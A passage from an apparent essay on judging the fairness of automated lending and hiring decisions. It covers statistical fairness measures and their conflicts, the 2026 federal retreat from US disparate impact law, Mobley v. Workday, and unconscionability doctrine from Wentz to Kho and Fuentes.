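Here r is the overall approval rate (390 / 700, or 55.7%), and n_A and n_B are the numbers of applicants in the two groups. The standard error is 4.2 percentage points. The gap of 15 points is 3.6 times the standard error, and chance would produce a gap that wide only about three times in ten thousand.

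With a tenth of the applicants, the lender approves 30 of 50 and 9 of 20. The rates and the impact ratio are unchanged, but the standard error rises to 13 points, so the gap is about 1.1 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. If the lender had approved one more person from group B, the ratio would have been 0.83 and it would have passed.

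Very large samples cause the reverse problem. If half a million people from each group apply and the lender approves 60% of one group and 59% of the other, the gap is about ten standard errors wide, although the ratio is 0.98. The gap is real but may be too small to matter. The Uniform Guidelines allow for both problems. A gap too small to violate the four-fifths rule can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it rests on few people. In a 1977 case about jury selection, the Supreme Court suggested that a gap of more than two or three standard deviations would look suspicious.

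The ratio also depends on which decision the auditor counts. A lender that approves 98% of one group and 94% of another has an impact ratio of 0.96. But it refuses 2% of the first group and 6% of the second, which is three times the rate. For a lender that refuses few people, or a benefits agency that accuses few people of fraud, comparing the rates of refusal or accusation is more informative.

### Counting the mistakes

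Approval rates don't account for whether applicants could repay. If group B's applicants default more often, a careful lender will approve fewer of them, and many people would not call that unfair. Two other measures take repayment into account.

Equal error rates require the lender to make each kind of mistake at the same rate in every group. Among people who would have repaid, the false positive rate is the share whom the lender refuses. ("Positive" here means that the model flags someone as a likely defaulter.) The false negative rate is the share of would-be defaulters whom the lender approves.

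A model is calibrated if its scores match actual outcomes in each group. Of the applicants it gives a 20% chance of default, about 20% should default, whichever group they belong to. A lender that sets interest rates by risk needs a calibrated model to charge people what their loans cost. For yes-or-no decisions, a similar test compares positive predictive value, the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted. If it is 80% for one group and 60% for another, a refusal is weaker evidence of default for the second group.

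An auditor can calculate approval rates from the lender's files, but some other measures of fairness depend on whether the people the lender refused would have repaid, which the lender never finds out. The auditor has to estimate this, perhaps from how those people handled loans elsewhere, or persuade the lender to approve a small random sample of people it would normally refuse. Approval rates are popular partly because they don't require this information.

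The best-known dispute over these measures concerned COMPAS. ProPublica reported in 2016 that among defendants in Broward County who did not reoffend, the tool had rated 44.9% of Black defendants as higher risk, against 23.5% of white defendants. The company that sold COMPAS replied that a high score meant about the same likelihood of reoffending for both races. ProPublica was comparing false positive rates, while the company was comparing predictive values, and both sets of figures were broadly right.

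### Why the measures conflict

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 how both sides could be right. Her formula links the measures within any one group:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- FPR is the false positive rate, the share of good risks whom the lender refuses.
- p is the group's default rate, the share of its applicants who would default if they got the loan.
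- PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted.
- FNR is the false negative rate, the share of would-be defaulters whom the lender approves.

The formula follows from counting applicants. Suppose a group has N applicants, of whom pN would default. The lender correctly refuses (1 − FNR) × pN of them. A fraction PPV of all its refusals are correct, so for each correct refusal there are (1 − PPV)/PPV mistaken ones. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of refused applicants who would have repaid. Dividing that by (1 − p)N, the total number who would repay, gives the formula.

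Now suppose the lender treats two groups identically on PPV, at 0.8, and on FNR, at 0.2, but 20% of one group would default and 10% of the other. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the results are:

| | Default rate 20% | Default rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 200 | 100 |
| Would default, and refused | 160 | 80 |
| Would repay, but refused | 40 | 20 |
| Everyone refused | 200 | 100 |
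| Good risks | 800 | 900 |
| False positive rate | 5.0% | 2.2% |

The lender approves 80% of applicants in the first group and 90% in the second, for an impact ratio of 0.89, so it passes the four-fifths rule. It also passes on predictive value and on false negatives. It fails on false positives, because a creditworthy applicant in the first group is more than twice as likely to be turned away as one in the second.

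The lender cannot fix this without giving something up. To lower the first group's false positive rate to 2.2% while keeping PPV at 0.8, it would have to refuse about 89 people instead of 200. It would then refuse 71 of the 200 defaulters and lend to the other 129. Alternatively, it could still refuse 160 defaulters while refusing only 18 people who would repay, but it would need a model that predicts this group's defaults much better, and PPV would rise to 0.9 for this group alone.

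The conflict disappears if the groups have the same default rate, or if the model predicts perfectly, since PPV is then 1 and nobody is wrongly refused a loan. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for risk scores, with calibration in place of equal predictive value. Outside those exceptions, no lender can meet an overseer's demand for outcomes that are fair by every measure.

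An auditor has to choose among measures of fairness, and the choice depends on whose complaint she takes most seriously. Equal false positive rates protect people who were denied loans they would have repaid. Calibration protects borrowers from paying for risks they don't pose, and lenders from bad loans. Equal approval rates make sense when the auditor distrusts the default figures. She may have good reason to, because high interest makes a loan harder to repay. A group that has long borrowed on unfair terms may have a high default rate partly for that reason, and a model trained on its history will then treat the effect of those terms as a sign that the group is risky.

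### When an unequal outcome is unlawful

American discrimination law does not choose among these measures. It asks whether the deployer can justify the gap.

The Supreme Court established the rule of disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power required a high school diploma or a pass in a general intelligence test for certain jobs. These requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither was significantly related to doing the work. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination in employment, also covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". Congress wrote the rule into the statute in 1991.

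A claim now goes through three steps.

1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact on a group that the law protects.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If it succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with a smaller impact.

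Courts use much the same steps for lending, as *Algorithmic UDAP* (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025) explains in comparing disparate impact with the separate ban on unfair practices in consumer protection law. Suppose an applicant from group B traces the gap in approvals to the lender's use of postcodes, and the lender answers that postcodes help it predict defaults. The applicant then produces a model without postcodes that predicts just as well and approves 55% of her group. The outcome is now unfair because the lender failed to use the better model, so the standard of comparison is the best practice available to the lender.

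The comparison at the first step can also be flawed. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the workers in an Alaskan salmon cannery were mostly non-white, and those in the company's better jobs were mostly white. The Supreme Court held that this difference alone was not enough to support a claim of discrimination. The workers had to identify the practice that caused it, and to compare the racial makeup of the better jobs with that of the people qualified for them.

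A worker may be unable to single out one practice inside a neural network, because its inputs all act together. The 1991 amendments let the worker treat the whole decision process as one practice if its elements cannot be separated for analysis. The third step may be easier against software than against human managers, because some of the about equally accurate models that Meyer and colleagues describe will probably produce smaller gaps than others. But the worker needs the training data to find such a model, and the deployer holds that data.

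The 1991 amendments forbid employers to adjust results by group, including by using different cut-off scores for different races or sexes. Separate cut-offs are the most direct way to even out error rates when the groups differ.

### The federal retreat

Federal agencies have largely stopped defending the disparate impact doctrine. In April 2025 President Trump ordered them to give claims under it low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). In December 2025 the Justice Department rescinded parts of its own rules, arguing that Title VI, which bans discrimination in federally funded programmes, covers only intentional discrimination.

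The broadest attack came on June 9, 2026, when the department's Office of Legal Counsel issued *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion for the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. The Office concluded that the EEOC's reading of the statute is unconstitutional because it pushes employers to make decisions based on race. Its main example was New Haven, which feared a disparate impact lawsuit and threw out the results of a fire department promotion exam on which white firefighters had done best. The Supreme Court held in 2009 that throwing out the results was unlawful discrimination.

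The Office kept the three steps but made each much harder on workers. From the start of the case, workers must trace the gap to a specific practice. Employers need only show that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful", and tests and background checks are presumed to relate to the job. Any alternative must work just as well, taking cost into account, and the worker loses if that is reasonably debatable. On this reading, disparate impact serves only to expose practices that probably conceal intentional discrimination. A hiring model trained to predict performance would almost always survive a challenge under this test.

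Law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson think the Office misdescribed how the standard of proof works and misread the statute's text and purpose, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). The text seems to favour them on the employer's defence. *Wards Cove* had left workers with the burden of disproving a business justification, and Congress overrode that part of the decision in 1991 by requiring employers to "demonstrate" necessity. A presumption in the employer's favour returns much of that burden to workers.

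*Griggs* is also a problem for the Office, because the Court imposed liability there even though the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent. The Office replied that there was a serious risk of such intent, since Duke Power had segregated its jobs and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. The Office's argument is stronger as a prediction of how the Supreme Court will rule. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), the Court read a similar limit into the Voting Rights Act, requiring circumstances that strongly suggest intentional discrimination, and the Office borrowed heavily from that decision.

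For now, the opinion does not amend Title VII or bind courts, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes. Its practical effect is on the agencies. The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) lists a plan to rescind the EEOC's version of the Uniform Guidelines, with a final rule projected for November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review, and the EEOC does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December.

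Rescinding the Guidelines would remove the four-fifths rule from the EEOC's guidance, along with the instructions employers follow to prove that a test predicts performance. Workers and states could still sue, but employers would lose the accepted method of defending themselves. Other agencies' use of the Guidelines would not change. Courts may keep treating the Guidelines as persuasive, though the National Law Review considers that an open question.

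A July proposal (EEOC, 2026) would also end the reports in which larger employers break down their workforce by job, race and sex. The agency estimates that these reports cost employers about $273 million a year. Without them, outsiders would find it harder to tell which employers to investigate.

Several states are moving the other way. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, reports that 14 attorneys general issued joint guidance on September 17, 2026, stating that disparate impact claims remain valid under state and federal law.

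Disparate impact claims are less secure in lending than in employment. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows them, so Gillis and colleagues expect that only Congress could remove them there. The Court has never ruled on whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows them, and claims under that act rest on lower court decisions and a regulation. Gillis and colleagues thought that changing the regulation might be enough to end those claims, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed a change in November 2025. Someone refused an ordinary personal loan therefore has a weaker claim than someone refused a mortgage or a job.

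### Mobley v. Workday

The main court test of these rules for AI is a private lawsuit, so the federal retreat cannot stop it. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He alleged that employers using its platform had rejected him for more than 100 jobs, often within minutes of his applying. According to court filings cited in Sellers (2026), *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, Workday's tools rejected about 1.1 billion applications in the period at issue.

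On June 22, 2026, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco let most of the case against Workday continue. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds but allowed claims on behalf of Black applicants, women and people over 40. She also allowed a claim that the software uses stand-ins for disability, such as gaps in employment. Workday had argued that California's discrimination law does not protect people in other states who apply for jobs outside California. Lin held that the law can protect them if Workday directed the conduct from its California headquarters.

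The age claim is especially well protected from the Office of Legal Counsel's argument. Age discrimination in employment has its own statute, and the Supreme Court has held that it allows disparate impact claims. The Office expressly left that statute aside because the Constitution treats age differently from race. The state claims don't depend on Title VII either.

Workday denies discriminating and says its software considers only qualifications. With over a billion rejections, almost any gap between groups will be statistically significant, so a significant gap alone will not settle much. The plaintiffs will also have to show which practice caused a gap, and the court will have to decide which applicants to compare. Workday serves many employers with different jobs and applicants. A tool that favours older applicants at one firm and younger ones at another could show no overall gap, and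 an overall gap could come from a handful of employers.

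## How courts trade one kind of unfairness against the other

A judge has to reach one decision from procedural and substantive findings, which often differ in strength. For example, a seller may behave politely but charge an outrageous price, or bully a customer into terms only slightly worse than usual. American courts most often handle such cases with a sliding scale, and judges used something like it before it had a name.

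### From carrots to a rule

In 1947 a Pennsylvania farmer named Wentz agreed to sell his carrots to the Campbell Soup Company for $23 to $30 a ton. After the market price rose to $90, he sold some of the crop to someone else, and Campbell sued to make him deliver. In *Campbell Soup Co. v. Wentz* (1948), a federal appeals court refused to order delivery because it thought the contract as a whole was too one-sided. One clause let Campbell turn carrots away in certain circumstances and still stop Wentz from selling them elsewhere. The court hardly criticized the signing, remarking only that skilful draftsmen had obviously written the form for the buyer's benefit.

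The drafters of the Uniform Commercial Code later cited the case as an example of what section 2-302 was for. Lonegrass counts it as an early use of the sliding scale, because very harsh terms made up for a very slight defect in the bargaining.

According to David Beglin's *Sliding Scales of Justice?*, the law professor John Spanogle turned this pattern into a general rule in 1969. Spanogle had studied the courts of equity, which could withhold their remedies from people who had dealt unfairly. He found that around 1900 these courts paid less attention to faults in the bargaining as the terms got harsher. He proposed that a court should need only mild procedural abuse to find a contract unfair if a term was severely harsh, and only a mildly harsh term if the procedural abuse was severe. Judges had already been doing the first, but the second was Spanogle's own extension, and California's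 Supreme Court did not decide a case on it until fifty years later.

### California's two directions

California declined to adopt section 2-302 because legislators feared judges would overturn contracts the parties had thoroughly negotiated. They changed their minds in 1979, after door-to-door salesmen pressured elderly and poor homeowners into buying overpriced goods on credit secured against their houses. The new law copied the wording of section 2-302 and applied it to every kind of contract.

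The state's judges then produced two competing tests within two years. In a 1981 case, a clause in the promoter Bill Graham's contract sent disputes to arbitration, a private hearing that replaces a court case, and the arbitrator came from his opponent's union. The state Supreme Court asked whether the contract was one of adhesion and, if so, whether the clause defeated Graham's reasonable expectations or was unduly oppressive. It struck the clause down without weighing one kind of unfairness against the other.

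*A & M Produce* (1982) introduced the split between procedure and substance, and a sliding scale that worked in one direction. The court wrote that the greater the surprise or the inequality of bargaining power, the less unreasonable a shift of risk it would tolerate. The court didn't need this rule to decide the case, because FMC's form had serious faults of both kinds and Abatti would have won anyway. Lawyers treat such a remark as dictum, meaning that later courts need not follow it.

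*Carboni v. Arrospide* (1991) reversed the scale. A desperate borrower whom no other lender would accept took a $99,000 loan at 200% interest on a take-it-or-leave-it basis. Even assuming that the procedural unfairness was slight, the court refused to enforce the rate because the substantive unfairness was severe. It was the first California court to decide a case using the scale. Later judges preferred this version. Beglin found six decisions before 2000 that invoked it, and only one after *Carboni* that even repeated the wording of *A & M Produce*.

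In *Armendariz* (2000), the California Supreme Court combined the two directions, saying that the more oppressive the term, the less evidence of procedural unfairness a court needs, "and vice versa". The court did not need the "vice versa" to strike down the employer's one-sided form. For the next nineteen years, California judges recited both directions but applied only the first, which came from *Carboni*. Claimants had to show some flaw in how the contract was signed, but the terms then decided the case.

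The formula spread anyway. Beglin counts at least nine other jurisdictions where *Armendariz* influenced the law. His 2022 search for state decisions containing both "unconscionability" and "sliding scale" returned 430, with 329 from California and 19 from New Jersey, the next highest.

### Kho's four minutes

Ken Kho repaired cars for a Toyota dealership in Oakland. In 2013, three years after Kho started, a porter brought some papers to his workstation and waited three or four minutes while he signed them. Nobody gave him a copy. One of the papers contained an arbitration clause, a single paragraph of 51 lines. Kho said the type was 7 points, and the dealership said it was 8.5.

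Kho left in 2014 and claimed unpaid wages through the state's Labor Commissioner, whose hearings are meant to be quick and cheap. A worker files a simple form, the hearing officer can explain the issues and help question witnesses, and the commissioner collects the money if the worker wins. On the Friday before Kho's Monday hearing, the dealership asked a court to order arbitration instead. Its lawyer came to the hearing, handed Kho the papers and left. The officer held the hearing anyway and awarded Kho $158,546 in wages, damages, interest and penalties.

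A trial judge set the award aside because the officer should have waited for the dealership, but refused to order arbitration. The Court of Appeal disagreed about arbitration. It called the procedural unfairness "extraordinarily high" but found nothing objectionable in the terms. It reasoned that other laws already made the employer pay for the arbitrator, and that Kho might have ended up in formal proceedings anyway because either side could take a commissioner's decision to a full trial.

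California's Supreme Court ruled for Kho by six votes to one in 2019. It held that because the signing had been so unfair, even "a relatively low degree" of substantive unfairness could make the agreement unenforceable. It found that much unfairness in the arbitration process that replaced Kho's right to a commissioner's hearing. The agreement did not explain how to start an arbitration, or how Kho, a mechanic, could find the retired judge it required as arbitrator. He would have to draft legal pleadings, answer the other side's demands for evidence and follow the technical rules of a civil trial. If he won, he would have to go to court to turn the award into a judgment.

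Workers may validly give up the commissioner's hearing, and the court thought it a close question whether this form of arbitration was an acceptable substitute. It decided only that an employer may not coerce or mislead workers into that exchange. The same clause might therefore bind a colleague who had a week to consider it, a readable copy and someone to answer questions.

### Justice Chin's dissent

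Justice Ming Chin, dissenting, thought the majority had changed the doctrine while claiming to apply it. According to Beglin, Chin argued that earlier courts had stated this direction of the scale only in dicta. He was right about that, but a supreme court is free to adopt a rule that it has previously only mentioned.

Chin's argument from principle is more serious. California judges had always refused to interfere with a contract unless it was worse than "a simple old-fashioned bad bargain." Its terms had to be unduly oppressive or shock the conscience. Chin argues that a term cannot meet that standard if, as the majority conceded, it might be acceptable in another case. Beglin answers that harshness depends on context. The official comments tell courts to judge one-sidedness in light of the background and needs of the particular case, and that background includes how an employer got a signature.

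Trading one kind of unfairness against the other works if we think of a term as a concession. An employee might reasonably give up a free hearing for an expensive one if they understand the choice, perhaps in return for a good job, but it is unreasonable to rush them into the same term in four minutes. The approach works less well for prices, because a fair interest rate does not become too high when the lender rushes the borrower.

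Chin also objected that "relatively low" is vague because it leaves open what the comparison is and how low is enough. Beglin replies that judges had been grading harshness since the 1990s without trouble, and cites Brian McCall's study of decisions from 2013 to 2017, which found the results highly predictable. This reply is only partly convincing, because standard forms usually favour whoever wrote them, at least a little. When a court requires only a little unfairness, far more contracts lie near the line than when it requires a lot, so more cases will depend on one judge's sense of degree. The practical limit comes from the procedural side, since *Kho* involved much more procedural unfairness than an ordinary job offer does. When Beglin wrote in 2024, no reported decision citing *Kho* had thrown out an employment contract merely for being a take-it-or-leave-it form.

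Chin and the majority also disagreed about precedent. In 2013 the same court had said that arbitration of wage claims was acceptable if it was accessible and affordable. Littler, a law firm that represents employers, sides with Chin because it thinks the majority demanded considerably more than that. Chin also argued that Kho could have used the clause's reference to the California Arbitration Act to work out how to start an arbitration. The majority answered that he had no copy of the clause.

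The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told the US Supreme Court that California had distorted its doctrine to get around the Federal Arbitration Act, which requires states to treat arbitration agreements like other contracts. The Court declined to hear the case.

### A contract nobody could read

*Kho* listed "fine-print terms" among its examples of substantively unfair terms. One appeals court, in *Davis v. TWC Dealer Group* (2019), took this to mean tiny type, which made an illegible contract unfair in its terms as well as in how it was made. Another appeals court rejected that reading in *Fuentes v. Empire Nissan*, and the Supreme Court settled the disagreement on February 2, 2026.

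Evangelina Fuentes applied for a job at a car dealership and had five minutes for a packet of forms. The packet included an arbitration agreement that fit 900 words into about three vertical inches, according to JD Supra's *Tiny Fonts, Narrow Holding*. The trial judge found the type "so blurry and broken up that it is nearly unreadable". The company dismissed her after she took medical leave for cancer treatment, and she sued.

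The Supreme Court counted the blurry type only as procedural unfairness. Public Citizen's *California Supreme Court on Fine Print and Unconscionability* quotes the court as adding that such type can lower how much substantive unfairness a claimant must show. The court also found that the appeals judges had made two mistakes. They had relied on a presumption in favour of arbitration without deciding how unfair the signing was, when they should have scrutinised the terms closely and read anything ambiguous against the company that drafted it. They had also ordered arbitration before the trial judge could consider Fuentes's separate argument that no valid contract existed.

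Under the ruling on legibility, unreadable type counts only as procedural unfairness. If it also counted as substantive unfairness, a sufficiently illegible contract would fail even if its terms were fair.

It also makes Fuentes's case harder. The arbitration clause bound both sides ("I and the Company both"), so her best argument about the terms comes from two confidentiality agreements she signed later. Axelrad (2026) recounts in *California Supreme Court* that these seemed to let only the employer take certain claims to court. The justices sent the case back for the trial judge to decide what the documents mean together. If the documents are even-handed and there was a contract, the court may have to enforce an agreement that Fuentes could not physically read. Chief Justice Guerrero, the only dissenter, would have required arbitration immediately, Ettinger (2026) reports.

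### Three rules compared

California's rule sits between two others. Lonegrass calls the older one the conventional approach, under which a claimant must bring strong evidence of both kinds of unfairness and a surplus of one cannot cover a shortage of the other. At the opposite end, some courts will act on one kind alone if it is extreme. The three rules give different answers to the same contracts:

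| Contract | Strong showing of each | Scale, with some of each | One extreme defect enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruinous interest on a standard form, no tricks (*Carboni*) | Enforce | Refuse | Refuse |
| Coerced signing, mildly unfair terms (*Kho*) | Enforce | Refuse | Refuse |
| Unreadable form, even-handed terms | Enforce | Enforce | Refuse, if bad procedure can suffice |
| Ruinous interest, freely negotiated with a lawyer's help | Enforce | Enforce | Refuse, if bad terms can suffice |

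Ohio's Supreme Court reaffirmed the conventional approach in 2009 over a dissent that favoured a sliding scale. The conventional approach has the advantage that businesses can rely on a signature unless they both behaved unfairly and wrote unfair terms. Its weakness is that courts using it generally refuse to treat an ordinary contract of adhesion as procedurally unfair, so a company whose staff are polite to customers can put almost any term in its standard form.

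The scale avoids this only if a standard form counts as some procedural unfairness, and courts disagree on this point. California courts generally accept that it does. The Illinois Supreme Court has objected that people sign such forms for credit cards, rental cars and phone service, and that these contracts can't all be unfair. In 2006 the New Jersey Supreme Court thought the form sufficient in a case brought by a 78-year-old borrower with a sixth-grade education. But four years later it ruled against a consumer who had had time to read a fairly typical form and could have bought the same service elsewhere.

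Twelve state supreme courts adopted or reaffirmed the scale between 2000 and 2012. Lonegrass read their decisions and found that the courts seldom use it with any precision. Most describe it, go through the facts and announce a result, without explaining how much of one kind of unfairness made up for how little of the other. The scale may not guide these judges' decisions, and may only give them words for an overall impression.

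Five of the twelve (Illinois, Missouri, New Mexico, Vermont and Washington) had gone further and held that one kind of unfairness can be enough. That unfairness is nearly always in the contract's terms, usually an extreme price or a clause that cuts off any useful remedy. In *Brower v. Gateway 2000* (1998), a New York court found nothing wrong with how a computer company had presented its contract, but it refused to make customers arbitrate under rules that required an advance fee of $4,000, more than most of the computers cost.

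Hardly any court has voided a contract for bad procedure alone, although Mississippi's Supreme Court voided an arbitration clause on that basis in 2002. A New Jersey judge explained that, in practice, few people would sue over a contract that was otherwise fair. Lonegrass adds that a rule against bad procedure mostly produces more disclosure and more time to read, which do little for consumers who don't understand contracts.

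Beglin would allow such claims. Many clauses that are not unconscionable still do harm, such as one requiring a worker to sue in a distant state, and nobody should lose a legal right through a form she had no chance to understand. His example takes the facts of *Fuentes* and assumes the terms are lawful. He wrote before the Supreme Court ruled, and his proposal is hard to reconcile with the Court's insistence on examining the terms. His argument is strongest for employees, who have more to lose by refusing than shoppers do.

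### Why one defect should make up for the other

One justification is that harsh terms are evidence of an unfair bargaining process. People do not normally agree to pay ten times the going rate, so when someone has, a judge can infer that she misunderstood the deal or had nowhere else to go. The court in *Williams* suggested this reasoning in a footnote, and Arizona's Supreme Court relied on it in *Maxwell v. Fidelity Financial Services* (1995). The buyers in *Maxwell* had used their home as security to finance a water heater that did not work, at a total cost of about half the home's value.

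A harsh term is better evidence of a flawed choice when people usually notice that kind of term. Borrowers usually notice an interest rate, so an absurd rate suggests that something went wrong with the choice. Almost nobody notices an arbitration clause. A buyer who misses a harsh one would have missed a mild one too, so a judge learns very little about her from its harshness beyond what is already known about unread forms.

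If a high interest rate matters only as evidence of defective consent, the lender can rebut that evidence. Suppose the lender proves that the borrower had a lawyer, a week to think and three cheaper offers, and still chose to pay 200% interest. The court must then enforce the rate, as Beglin accepts in a footnote.

The inference does not explain *Kho* either. Judges have to infer what happened at a signing because they were not there, but they can read the terms directly, however the employer behaved.

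The other justification treats unfair bargaining and unfair terms as separate wrongs, each of which matters in its own right. A Florida court said that it would step in over unfair terms even for people who "owe their predicament largely to their own stupidity and carelessness". On this view, a lender whose terms are unfair loses even after proving that the borrower chose freely, because a court should not help collect such a debt. Opponents call this paternalism, arguing that a judge who overrides an informed choice replaces the borrower's values with her own and may take away the only loan on offer.

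If procedural and substantive unfairness each count on their own, enough of one should be sufficient for a court to refuse to enforce a term, and requiring at least a little of the other looks arbitrary. California's Supreme Court defended the requirement in *Gentry v. Superior Court* (2007). It reasoned that where nothing was wrong with the bargaining, a court can presume that the person got something in return for the harsh term, and that it is not a court's job to repair a badly negotiated deal. The presumption is reasonable for a business with advisers but much less so for someone choosing between identical forms. However, an ordinary form contract already meets California's minimum for procedural unfairness, so the requirement rarely protects a company that deals with consumers. It mainly protects contracts that both sides really negotiated.

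The reasoning in *Kho* fits neither account well. The majority wrote that courts enforce arbitration agreements out of respect for a voluntary choice, and that this reason loses force as the choice becomes less voluntary. On this view, consent is a kind of permission. A person can permit quite unfavourable treatment if she knows what she is agreeing to, but the less real her agreement, the less it permits the other side to do. This explains why courts require less unfairness in the terms when the signing was defective, but it gives no reason to strike down a ruinous rate that someone knowingly accepted. The two directions of the scale probably have different justifications, which may be why judges took so much longer to act on one than on the other.

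### How often the claims succeed

Some lawyers regard unconscionability as a hopeless argument. Boliek (2022), in *Upgrading Unconscionability*, tested this by cataloguing the 364 decisions that cite *Williams* and the 450 that cite *A & M Produce*, about nine tenths of the latter from California. Excluding arbitration clauses, she reports that the argument succeeded in 14.8% of the *Williams* group and 5.3% of the *A & M Produce* group, and she calls the lower figure "almost a random probability".

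These percentages understate a claimant's chances. Boliek divides by every decision that cites the case, including those about arbitration and those she marked "not applicable", a category that takes in rehearings and lower-court rulings later decided on appeal. Counting only claims that a court clearly accepted or rejected gives a different picture:

| Case cited | Clause in dispute | Succeeded | Failed | Boliek's percentage | Share of decided claims |
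|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Williams* | Arbitration | 17 | 56 | 4.7% | 23% |
| *Williams* | Other | 54 | 156 | 14.8% | 26% |
| *A & M Produce* | Arbitration | 103 | 103 | 22.9% | 50% |
| *A & M Produce* | Other | 24 | 93 | 5.3% | 21% |

Outside arbitration, claimants win between a fifth and a quarter of the time in both groups, so the apparent gap between California and everywhere else mostly disappears. The outlier is the 50% win rate against arbitration clauses in the mainly Californian group. Boliek attributes this to judges' scepticism about such clauses, but California employers may also have written worse ones.

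The figures don't show how often the scale changed a result, because Boliek did not record how strong each kind of unfairness was. They also cover only disputes that reached a written decision, which are unlikely to resemble the many that people settle or never take to court.

### Germany and the European Union

Section 138 of the German Civil Code voids a usurious contract when the price is conspicuously out of proportion to what is given in return and someone has exploited the victim's predicament, inexperience, poor judgment or weak will. In the late 1970s a court in Stuttgart argued that an unusually strong element could make up for one that was weak or missing, an idea lawyers called the sandheap theorem. The Federal Court of Justice rejected this sliding scale in 1981 and required every element to be present.

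Borrowers still have some protection, because the same section also bans contracts that offend good morals. Under that ban, German courts presume that a commercial lender took advantage of a consumer's weaker position once the interest rate reaches about twice the market rate, though the lender can try to disprove this. The courts therefore reach roughly the result in *Carboni* without trading one defect against the other, by openly treating the harsh rate as evidence that the lender took advantage.

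EU law applies different tests to different types of contract term. Under the 1993 directive on unfair terms in consumer contracts, a term that the parties did not individually negotiate is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. A judge does not also have to find trickery. But the directive exempts the main subject of the contract and the adequacy of the price from this test, as long as the wording is plain and intelligible. A plainly stated interest rate of 200% would therefore escape review under the directive, though national usury laws might still prohibit it.

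Whether the exemption applies depends largely on what "plain" means. In *Kásler* (2014), about a Hungarian mortgage in Swiss francs, the EU's Court of Justice held that the borrower must be able to work out what the term will cost her, and that correct grammar is not enough. National legislatures may also drop the exemption and let judges review prices.

### What the court does next

The remedy matters to the parties as much as the finding does. A judge can refuse to enforce the contract, cut out the bad clause or limit its effect. In *Wentz* the court refused to help enforce the contract. In *Jones v. Star Credit*, the overpriced freezer case, the judge limited the price to the $619.88 that the couple had already paid, so they kept the freezer and owed nothing more.

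Cutting out a clause works when the fault is confined to it, but in *Armendariz* the employer's form restricted the damages employees could win and, more importantly, did not require the employer to arbitrate its own claims. The court could delete words but would not add them, so it threw out the whole arbitration agreement. A procedural defect raises a similar difficulty because it usually affects everything the person signed that day. Striking one clause from a folded form does not give the customer the chance to read the rest.

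A mild remedy also weakens the incentive to write fair terms. If judges only reduce excessive terms to reasonable ones, a company has little to lose by including an excessive term, and most customers never sue. For that reason, the EU's Court of Justice has generally forbidden national judges to rewrite unfair terms. They must disregard an unfair term and enforce the rest of the contract, if it can survive without the term.

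These remedies have very different results for the lender that charges 90% when a fair rate is 12%. A judge who deletes the interest clause gives the borrower free credit. If the judge instead lowers the rate to 12%, the lender earns what an honest competitor would on that loan and can keep charging 90% to borrowers who don't go to court.

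## Is a fair process enough?

An overseer who does not want to choose between market prices, costs and error rates as a standard for judging outcomes could audit only the process and accept whatever results. This would also save her the cost of a second audit. Colorado's legislature did roughly this in 2026, when it replaced a duty to prevent discrimination with rules about notice and review.

### The argument for auditing only process

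The argument has three premises:

1. People disagree about which outcomes are fair.
2. They can agree on which procedures are fair.
3. Whatever a fair procedure produces is fair.

If all three are true, an auditor who has checked the procedure has nothing left to check.

The dispute over COMPAS supports the claim that people disagree about outcomes, but people can disagree about the best outcome and still agree that some outcomes are bad. Two people might disagree about the right price for a $300 freezer, for example, without either of them defending $900. Disagreement is a good reason for an auditor to leave close cases alone, as judges do when they reserve a finding of unconscionability for gross unfairness, but a poor reason to ignore extreme cases like the $900 price.

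Hardly anyone opposes clear notice, consistent rules or a chance to reply, but agreement is harder to reach when someone has to write the procedure down. People surveyed by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues disagreed a good deal about which inputs a court's software should use, and those surveyed by Meyer and colleagues disliked the lotteries that some philosophers recommend. Some disagreements about procedure are also disagreements about results. For example, many people who object to the use of postcodes in lending do so because of who gets refused.

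The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known defence of the third premise in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974): "Whatever arises from a just situation by just steps is itself just." He imagined a society that has divided its wealth fairly, by whatever standard the reader likes. A million people each pay 25 cents extra to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain. Chamberlain ends up $250,000 richer, and Nozick asks who could complain, since everyone chose to pay. But the argument applies only if the starting situation is just. Williams bought her furniture in a segregated credit market, so by Nozick's test a faultless signing would not have been enough to make her contract fair.

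### Cakes, trials and bets

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which Nozick was answering, John Rawls asked when a procedure can make its result fair and distinguished three kinds of procedural justice.

**Perfect procedural justice** exists when people have a separate standard for a fair result and a procedure that is sure to meet it. For example, if a fair division of a cake means equal slices, people can have the person who cuts it take the last slice.

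**Imperfect procedural justice** exists when people have a separate standard for a fair outcome but no procedure that always meets it. A criminal court should convict only the guilty, but a well-run trial sometimes convicts an innocent person.

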